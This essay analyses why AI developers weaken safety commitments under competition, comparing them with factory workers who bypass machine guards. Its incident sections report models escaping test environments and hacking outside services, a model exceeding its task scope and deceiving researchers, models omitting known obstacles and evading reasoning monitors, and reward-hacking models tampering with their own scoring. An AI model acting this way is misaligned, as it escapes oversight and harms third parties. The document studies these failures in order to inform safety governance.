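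Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify this. He models the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each company spends on research, they take 69 months and the probability is 4.1%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between the two cases is useful but those inputs are not evidence about how dangerous AI is. When he removes the contest for the prize but changes nothing else, over 90% of the gap between 75% and 4.1% disappears. If he starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe, 69% of the corresponding gap disappears.

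### Cheaper computing can help or hurt

One might expect expensive computing power to make AI safer, because it slows everybody down. Jensen and colleagues show that it depends on how performance and safety are connected. In their model, firms buy computing power and divide it between the two:

Performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

Safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

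Here safety means the odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster. A and B are constants, α and β describe how quickly safety and performance grow with computing, and θ describes how much harder a system is to keep safe as it becomes more capable. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large safety tax.

If computing gets cheaper and a firm doubles the amount it buys for both safety and performance, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α, β and θ are all 0.5, safety improves by 19%. If θ is instead 1.5, safety falls by 16%, because the extra performance reduces it by more than the extra safety work raises it. In general, for identical firms, more expensive computing raises safety only when θ is greater than α/β.

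Nobody has measured θ for commercial models. The experiments on safety training suggest that it also depends on the training method, since better methods gave up much less capability for the same protection. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. With little competition, a firm can afford to spend some of the extra money on safety.

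### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In the models, competitive pressure gives a company a reason to loosen its rules. Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The original dates from September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to delay training or release until those measures were ready.

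An exception for competitors' behaviour existed almost from the start, and it grew. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the earlier versions. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the wording of version 3.0.

| Version | When Anthropic may go ahead without the full protection |
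|---|---|
| September 2023 | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with the authorities |
| October 2024, kept in May 2025 | When another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent measures |
| February 2026 | When Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |

The condition in the last row is much easier to meet than the one above it. Until 2026, Anthropic could relax its safety rules only if a competitor was dangerous. Under the wording Axios quotes, Anthropic will delay a model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it can end the delay once it judges for itself that a competitor is close behind, even if that competitor is just as careful.

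Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds a published roadmap for safety work, regular reports on the risks of its models, and rules for outside review of those reports. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, the power to approve the reviewers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this structure and the appendix of commitments related to competitors.

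These additions may well make Anthropic's decisions better informed, but a risk report doesn't stop a launch. The change therefore removes a safety measure when Anthropic has no significant lead, which is also when a commitment to pause would set the company back the most.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has defended the change. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that he said the old policy put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting them could force a ruinous slowdown. He didn't believe the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. A strict rule can fail under such pressure, as it did at Ajin, where supervisors let people walk into the cells while the lockout procedure stayed in force on paper. A weaker rule that a company follows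 may protect people better than a strict one that it evades by misjudging its own tests. But Karnofsky didn't describe any actual misjudgment, and Anthropic could have addressed the risk of biased tests by letting someone else run them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, was more direct, telling TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher cites two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, since investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate a long pause. Because they published this nineteen months before the change, it supports the factory mechanism better than an explanation made up afterwards would, though it is only one prediction about one company.

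Anthropic changed its policy openly, in a numbered version with a list of changes, so outsiders can see what it gave up. That makes it more like NASA, where engineers reviewed and formally accepted the damaged seals, than like Ajin. The sequence from 2023 to 2026 looks like the gradual decline in Diane Vaughan's theory in that each exception is wider than the last. But her theory is about people who stop seeing the danger because nothing goes wrong, and neither Karnofsky nor Kaplan claimed that the danger was smaller than Anthropic had thought.

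### OpenAI's clause on weaker rivals

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025, in the second version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capability in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks, without comparable protections, OpenAI may reduce the protections it requires for its own models in that field. Williams and colleagues reproduce the clause, which requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the other model fits this description, judge that the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the reduction publicly. OpenAI must also keep its protections stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

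OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2026 exception, because a rival's speed alone doesn't trigger it. But it still ties OpenAI's standard to that of its least careful competitor. Suppose OpenAI and two other companies each score 8 out of 10 for protection. If one of the others drops to 2, OpenAI may drop to 3, and so may the third company if it has the same clause. Protection could then fall at all three companies without any of them breaking its own rules.

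Such clauses are common. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred in some way to competitors' models when assessing their own. Some references are vague. Microsoft, for instance, considers what a model adds to the tools and models already available. Google DeepMind has also removed one condition about competitors. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it deleted that line in September.

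### When holding back makes no difference

Anthropic and OpenAI justify these clauses in nearly the same way. They argue that if a dangerous model without protections is already available, protecting a second one hardly lowers the total risk. This argument doesn't apply to machine safeguards, because a lock on the gate at Ajin protected the person inside the cell whatever other car-parts plants were doing.

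The argument can be right for AI, but only under conditions that Williams and colleagues set out. They start with misuse, for example by someone who wants help with a biological weapon. Such people must know that the unprotected model exists and can help them, they must be able to switch to it easily, and they must gain nothing from using two unprotected models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

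An invented example shows how much the first condition matters. Suppose 100 people want such help and would all try a famous chatbot, but only 30 of them have heard of another model that has no protections. As long as the chatbot refuses, 30 people get help. If the chatbot's developer removes its protections because the other model "is already out there", all 100 people get help.

The argument is even weaker for accidents. A chatbot that encourages delusions or gives bad medical advice does harm in proportion to its number of users. If a company with 10 million users drops its protections and one with 40 million follows, five times as many people are exposed. For loss of control, where an AI system escapes its developer's supervision, Williams and colleagues point out that if two models each carry a 1% risk, the combined risk is almost twice that of one model, and more if the systems can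 help each other.

The developer must also work out what a competitor's model can do and how well protected it is, usually from outside. Anthropic had trouble assessing the capabilities of even its own model. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely passed the threshold for stronger protection, but it applied the protection anyway. A company is also likely to judge a rival's protections weak if doing so would save it money.

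Williams and colleagues describe their brief as a short piece without formal peer review, and it contains no measurements. Its main point doesn't require any, because they only have to show that the companies' conclusion depends on conditions the companies haven't checked. They also compare the companies' argument to one that courts in some countries reject. If a worker was exposed to asbestos in five mines, and exposure in any two would have caused the disease, each mine's operator could claim that its own negligence made no difference, and nobody would be responsible.

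The race models offer another test of the argument because they predict how competitors respond when one firm slows down. In the two-firm example, if one firm commits to spending only 10% on speed, its rival's best response falls from 20% to about 15%, because it needs less speed to stay ahead. The probability of disaster falls from 20% to 13%, and even the firm that made the commitment does slightly better than if neither had. With five firms, one firm's restraint lowers the probability only from 28.6% to 25.8%, and that firm ends up worse off. If all five made the same commitment, the probability of disaster would be 10%.

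Restraint by one company therefore does some good in both cases, though the companies' argument gets stronger as the number of close competitors grows. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a believable commitment to safety can slow competitors down. In Gan's larger model, competitors slow down only partly, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Neither result supports the claim that holding back alone achieves nothing. But the commitment has to be believable, and a policy that a company can rewrite whenever a competitor catches up probably isn't.

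In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the difficulty depends heavily on how soon each firm can see that the other has stopped. If both can see this immediately, there is a limit to how far they will race. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, even though each would have stopped if the other had. The same is true when neither trusts the other to be rational.

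Competing firms can both keep holding back even without an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also models two firms, each of which may hold back now because it knows that speeding up would start a race later. When the danger is moderate, either racing or holding back can last. The firms in the model are hypothetical and calculate perfectly, but the results suggest that "our competitors won't stop" is partly a prediction that companies make true by acting on it.

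### Rules that companies read narrowly

A company can loosen a safety rule without rewriting it by interpreting the rule so that it doesn't apply. Critics accuse OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this classification should have triggered protections against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI says it is activating the associated protections, but on page 29 it concedes that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

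Gallagher reports that OpenAI defended itself by saying the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these protections only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. OpenAI says it has no robust way to measure that ability. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the framework and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

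Gallagher is not a neutral reporter of this dispute, since she writes for the Midas Project, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and violations of them, and wants independent experts to write the standards. Even by OpenAI's account, however, the company released a model without a protection when the need for it depended on the model's long-range autonomy, which OpenAI could not reliably measure. A cautious reading would have assumed that the model might have that autonomy.

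Employers make similar arguments about robot cells, for instance that an open gate makes lockout unnecessary. Ajin had to make its case to a judge, who examined the footage and ruled. By contrast, Gallagher points out that no independent body settles disputes over a safety framework before a model is released, so OpenAI's interpretation prevailed because OpenAI was releasing the model.

She gives two further examples. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against releasing any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying that the rule didn't apply to models for programming. A later xAI model lied 49% of the time. Google's framework requires new safety tests when an update materially improves performance. In February 2026 Google released an update to its "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6%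 on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its tests of the older model still applied. It later said that it had run additional tests and that these had confirmed the update was safe to launch.

The xAI case is the clearest of these because the limit was numerical and the model was well over it. All of these cases were reported by a group that looks for violations, and nobody seems to have counted how often companies followed their frameworks when doing so was to their disadvantage.

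### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its July 2026 index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts".

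Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies like itself that let customers download their models, because those customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. It added that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. Mistral was one of four companies that hadn't answered the institute's survey, so its low grade may partly reflect missing information.

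The reviewers' views are a reason to treat the grades with some caution. The panel includes prominent researchers, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who already considered advanced AI very dangerous, and the institute has long called for drastic action. A panel with other views might have given better grades, but it would have had more trouble disputing the finding on pauses, at least for Anthropic, because anyone can compare the versions of its safety rules. The grades also combine many factors and rely largely on public documents, so a C+ doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are safer in use than those of a company with a C.

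Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, rejects the companies' appeal to competition. He told Axios in March that they had created the race themselves by stalling regulation for years. He argues that if they had pressed governments to turn their voluntary commitments into law, no competitor could have undercut them. This is hard to test, since nobody knows whether such laws would have passed. Still, he raises an option that most of the race models leave out, because the firms in them cannot lobby.

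### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

Pressure can also come from a customer. The carmakers that Ajin supplied wanted parts quickly and left it to Ajin how to deliver them. The US Defense Department was more direct with Anthropic in early 2026. It wanted to use the company's Claude models without their restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused, and the department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios.

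Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the military's classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. Critics reply that its agreement allows broad military use, including surveillance of US citizens. If the critics are right, Anthropic lost a large customer by refusing and did little to prevent the uses it objected to, as one would expect from the argument about competitors. If OpenAI's terms rule out the worst uses, the department may have ended up with some of the restrictions it had tried to avoid.

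The refusal came within about a week of version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The same managers, under pressure in the same market, gave up one commitment that could hurt their business and kept another. One possible explanation is that the safety tax was larger for the commitment they gave up. A long pause could have pushed Anthropic out of the group of leading developers, while the dispute lost it one important customer and brought it a damaging label. Another is that customers respond differently to the two commitments. Claude went to the top of Apple's list of most downloaded apps in the days after the refusal, so the restriction gained Anthropic some business as well as losing it some, whereas few people choose a chatbot because its developer has promised to delay the next one.

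Neither explanation accounts for the order of events. Anthropic had to decide before it knew how the public would react, and it could have avoided the dispute by giving in. The case is therefore some of the better evidence that a developer will sometimes keep a measure that costs it money when it is free to drop it. The measure covers two uses, not military work in general. In July, Tegmark still named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies trying to work with the military.

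## Incidents, inspection and law as reasons to keep costly measures

Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms was one of several times in 2026 that a developer accepted a setback for the sake of safety. Between spring and autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own training and testing, and OpenAI cancelled a planned release. These decisions show that developers don't drop every measure that slows them down. But a factory that fits new guards the week after an accident also accepts a setback, and that doesn't prove it looks after its guards in ordinary times.

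### OpenAI's training pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided for each workload whether it could safely resume.

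On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns a score for each attempt. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run was still on hold because OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July incident with Hugging Face, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI had published the framework in 2023, long before this rule meant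 delaying a model, and it still followed the rule when it applied to Astra. The timing weakens this evidence, because OpenAI made the decision a few weeks after its models had attacked another company, when ignoring its own framework would have looked especially bad.

OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either. It says monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Detectors that need little computing power run all the time and pass anything suspicious to checks that need more, as with Anthropic's later classifiers. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the most serious alerts are false alarms, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An interlock stops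 a robot as soon as the gate opens, whereas an agent might carry on for an hour under this procedure. But the procedure puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as OSHA's lockout rule does with employers who prefer tags to locks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports. Reinforcement learning and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts the pause at 11 days, so it began on 20 September. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. They found several ways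 out, and OpenAI repaired the flaws and cut its frontier training off from the internet.

Neither pause stopped OpenAI from selling new models. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week of the second pause. OpenAI had already trained those models, so the pauses delayed future income but didn't affect current income. This makes them easier to bear than a halt to sales.

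OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume training. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes. In lockout, the person who would get hurt holds the key to the machine, but the decision to resume training belonged to the company that was losing time and money during the pause.

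### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar, relaying a report in the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that the company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would do without human help. In internal tests, however, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI described the problem more mildly in late September, saying that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users about the work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

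On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a better Astra, depending on the planned day. The delay was a real setback in a market where, according to Bloomberg, OpenAI and Anthropic are fighting a heated battle for business customers, but a modest one because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime.

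Whether the wait produced a safer model is less clear. Mowshowitz, who criticized OpenAI's reading of its own framework, reviews the safety report for the release in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI wrote in the report that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to omit obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, which sounds a lot like one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

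GPT-6.1 may have been much worse on these points, in which case GPT-6.2 met a standard its predecessor had failed. OpenAI may equally have accepted in November what it had refused in September, relying on stronger protections around the model. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Only results for both models on the same tests could show which explanation is right.

Even if the standard held, this case is weaker evidence about costly safety measures than it seems. An agent that exceeds its instructions and gives a misleading account of what it did is dangerous, but it is also a bad product, so a company preparing to sell it to banks has commercial reasons to wait. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has lasted partly because companies have commercial reasons to use it too. A model that customers loved and that endangered only other people would be a harder test.

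### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic's case began in a similar way. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly open to the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company halted.

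Anthropic stopped outside organisations from testing the cyber abilities of unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own such tests. Both had resumed by the end of August. Testers now have to isolate the test environment, check before each evaluation that the isolation works, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor it while it runs. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed human review and others needed a better version of the filter that blocks escape attempts.

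Anthropic said less about these pauses than OpenAI did about its own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Some of its training environments were probably already on hold then, since the pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, says the pause seems smaller than OpenAI's, but this is an impression, because Anthropic hasn't published how much training it stopped.

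Anthropic had already accepted another delay in April, three months before it reported the incidents. Its engineers were producing training environments faster than its systems could check them, and some let a model earn a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model might learn to hide what it is thinking. It froze all changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the system that runs them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Over 10% of the environments had problems.

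In a separate security effort that began the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

### Measures kept and measures repaired

OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's summer pauses were repairs. In each case a model had escaped an environment meant to contain it, or had been run in one that nobody had closed off, and the company stopped work until it had closed the gap. Ajin likewise ordered several hundred locks after Elsea's death, which didn't mean it had been keeping its safeguards under pressure. The pauses therefore fit the factory mechanism quite well, because that mechanism depends partly on a lack of feedback, and an incident reported in the newspapers is very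 strong feedback.

The April freeze fits less well, because Anthropic's own checks had found the defects, nobody outside the company had been harmed, and hardly anyone would have noticed if it had carried on. The freeze was still a smaller sacrifice than a training pause, since it applied only to changes in the environments, and Anthropic doesn't say that training stopped. The company also halted most new product features before the July incidents to support its security effort. But it did so partly to protect its own property, because it believed its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. OpenAI's slowing of Astra on 7 August is the other good example, since the company obeyed a written rule that already existed.

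A pause doesn't show how long such caution will last, because a pause is meant to end, so ending one isn't a removal. The standing requirements that the companies introduced along the way might erode, however. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. It concedes that its requirements slow releases.

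By then only four months had passed since the Hugging Face incident, far too short a time to see whether people relax when nothing goes wrong. There is certainly financial pressure. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until the following year, while Anthropic was days away from its own. The monitoring, at 20% of the computing it covers, looks like the obvious target for savings. Anthropic's classifiers once had a similar overhead, which the company cut to about 1% with a better design. OpenAI would be replacing its safeguard if it did the same and the new monitors caught as many planted attacks, but removing it if it saved money by monitoring fewer runs. Outsiders might have trouble telling which it had done.

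A measure can also weaken while it stays officially in force. Anthropic reports that its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. These reviewers were in much the same position as programmers who approve an agent's commands all day. Anthropic says it is tightening the conditions for dismissing a flag.

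Anthropic also got feedback without waiting for an accident, by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several released Claude models, did not go nearly as far. A factory could do something comparable by leaving a dummy in the robot cell and starting the robot. The experiment probably overstates what would happen if Anthropic only relaxed its checks, because all 80 environments were known to be faulty, compared with somewhat over a tenth of those in production. But it gives the people who fund the checks a concrete example of the behavior the checks are meant to prevent.

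Tests of this kind only help with dangers somebody has thought of. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has added tests for that behaviour, again making a repair after the fact.

### The duty to remove the incentive

EU law places duties on manufacturers before a machine reaches any worker, so safety doesn't depend only on how owners react to accidents. The Machinery Directive requires that guards and protective devices not be easy to bypass or disable. A new Machinery Regulation with the same aim replaces the directive in January 2027.

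ISO 14119 sets this out as a sequence of steps. The designer first mounts the interlock so that nobody can loosen it without a tool, then deals with the incentives identified with the matrix. If any incentives remain, the standard calls for extra obstacles, such as hiding the switch, putting it out of reach or coding it. A highly coded switch has more than a thousand possible codes, so a spare actuator from another machine will almost never work.

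The standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who follows an officially recognised standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements that standard covers. For most machines, the manufacturer declares conformity without an outside examination. National authorities can demand the technical file and order a dangerous machine off the market, but they inspect only a small share of the machines sold.

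The duty works unevenly. European law already required guards that were hard to bypass when the German insurers collected their 202 cases, yet most of the safeguards in those cases were easy to defeat, and a few machines arrived with the means to do it. Some of the machines may have been older than the rules. The duty's main achievement may be to make someone legally responsible for the burden a safeguard imposes at the design stage, when a camera or a better gripper is still cheap to add.

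Anthropic did something similar voluntarily when it replaced most permission prompts with an automated check. AI laws in California and New York, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models, focus on how developers handle severe risks. They contain no equivalent of the matrix for programmers who are tired of approving prompts.

### Late penalties and early advice

Enforcement against the firms that use machines tends to come late. At Ajin, more than eight years passed between the first internal email about skipped lockout and the commission's ruling on penalties. Repeated OSHA inspections had also failed to stop the bypassing at the unnamed Alabama plant before an employee complained. A late penalty can still deter other firms, but it does little to protect workers in the meantime. A manager under pressure has to weigh an immediate delay, which is certain, against a fine that may come years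 later or never.

Advice can reach a firm sooner. *A Randomized, Controlled Intervention of Machine Guarding and Related Safety Programs in Small Metal-Fabrication Businesses* (Parker, Brosseau and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial of this approach in 40 small metalworking firms in Minnesota. The researchers worked only with managers in one group of firms and also involved employees in the other. They scored the firms' machines and safety programmes at the start and again about a year later.

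Scores improved in both groups, and involving the employees made no clear difference. The improvement is encouraging, but every firm in the trial received some form of help, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the advice. Firms that agree to take part in a safety study may have been about to improve anyway, and some may have made repairs because they knew the researchers would come back. The scores also measure only the state of the guards and programmes at two moments, not injuries, and workers may remove a guard when no auditor is there.

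Small firms like these often lack the time and knowledge to guard a machine properly, and advice makes up for that. Anthropic and OpenAI employ some of the people who know most about the dangers of their models. When these companies drop a safety measure, they usually know what they are giving up, so advice is likely to achieve less with them than it did in Minnesota.

### What AI laws let outsiders check

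California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The full duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the EU, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The terms below come from the California law as signed, the New York law as the governor announced it in December 2025, and the EU's AI Act.

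| Law | Who checks | What they can see | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The state's emergency office receives reports and the attorney general enforces | The published framework, summaries of risk assessments, reports of serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | Published safety rules, incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeated violations |
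| EU, AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office | Documents on request, and the model itself, including source code if necessary | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines differ greatly in their effect. In the invented example of a four-week test before a launch, the delay cost the developer $140 million. A developer that considers only money will skip the test if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the probability of paying it. A single fine of $1 million can't change that decision, even if it is certain. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine is $1.2 billion, so skipping the test loses money on average once the probability of the full fine exceeds about 12%.

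This arithmetic leaves out the embarrassment that a lawsuit by the attorney general would cause a company about to list its shares, and the Commission's power to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The number of violations may also be open to dispute. At Ajin, the judge multiplied the penalty by treating each entry without a lock as a separate act, but it isn't obvious how many violations a court would count if a developer released one model without the promised tests.

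SB 53 matters more than its fines suggest because the attorney general can now sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, which previously risked only criticism. A dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could in principle go to court, though only after the release. But the law leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer, who may change it at any time by publishing the new version and the reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's rewriting of its commitment to pause would still be legal. The law may even encourage developers to write vaguer promises, since a precise one, such as a numerical limit on how often a model lies, is easier to enforce.

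In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, where the summer's problems arose. OpenAI already pays for such monitoring, so the change would cost it little and would impose the same burden on its competitors. The request serves OpenAI's interests, but it also shows how a legal duty removes a careful company's disadvantage. Anthropic asks for something broader, a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together.

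The two state offices will get most of their information from the developers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028. How well those audits work will depend largely on what the auditors can examine and how much warning the companies get. At Ajin, workers had heard about the OSHA inspector's visit before he reached them. Auditors who can read the logs of past training runs would be harder to fool if the logs are complete, but one of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.

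## Where the comparison with machine safeguards breaks down

A factory inspector who finds a bridged door switch knows what the switch was for and who is at risk, but an auditor who finds a change in an AI company's training logs may know neither. Such differences matter if they change why people remove a measure or what harm follows. They can also be informative. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and concluded that finding out why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a useful lesson.

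### Who bears the harm

A machinist who bypasses a safety switch risks his own hand, while an AI developer that drops a safety measure mostly puts other people at risk. Suppose a measure costs a developer $100 million and lowers the chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $500 million of harm on average, five times its cost. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm, the measure is worth $50 million to the developer. Dropping it would then leave the developer $50 million better off on average and society as a whole $400 million worse off. The developer would gain by keeping the measure only if it bore more than a fifth of the harm.

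Many machinists bypass safeguards even though they are the ones who get hurt, so a developer that bears a tenth of the harm should be more likely to remove a safety measure than the record on machines suggests. The difference is smaller for users, since a programmer who turns off permission prompts mainly endangers his own files or his employer's. It is also smaller between developers and factory managers, who don't operate the machines themselves.

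Factory owners were once in nearly the same position as the developer in the example. According to *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, a Roots of Progress essay on factory safety history, injured American workers had to sue their employers, and only about one in eight of those who sued received anything. In the 1910s, most states introduced workers' compensation, which required employers to make a fixed payment for almost every injury, whoever was at fault. A fatal accident, which had cost employers hundreds of dollars, now cost them a few thousand. Companies hired safety engineers, who enclosed moving parts and built locks that kept a machine from starting without its guard. In the steel industry, injuries fell from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939.

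Employers did much more about injuries once they had to pay for them, but workers' compensation doesn't explain the whole fall in injuries, because working hours and staff turnover also fell. The historian Mark Aldrich, whose work the essay relies on, allows for both and estimates that safety technology and practices about halved injury rates between 1926 and 1945. The essay leaves open whether Europe, where the law concentrated on strict rules for guards, did better or worse.

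Workers had the most to lose, but they didn't lead the change. American building workers and coal miners took part in more than 50,000 strikes in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, and only eleven were directly about safety. Coal miners struck against safety measures at least six times, five of them to oppose a new lamp. A company with thousands of employees can see from its accounts what injuries cost, but a single worker has to use an awkward guard every day and may never see an accident. Making AI developers pay for harm might therefore change their behaviour more than the risk of injury changes a machinist's.

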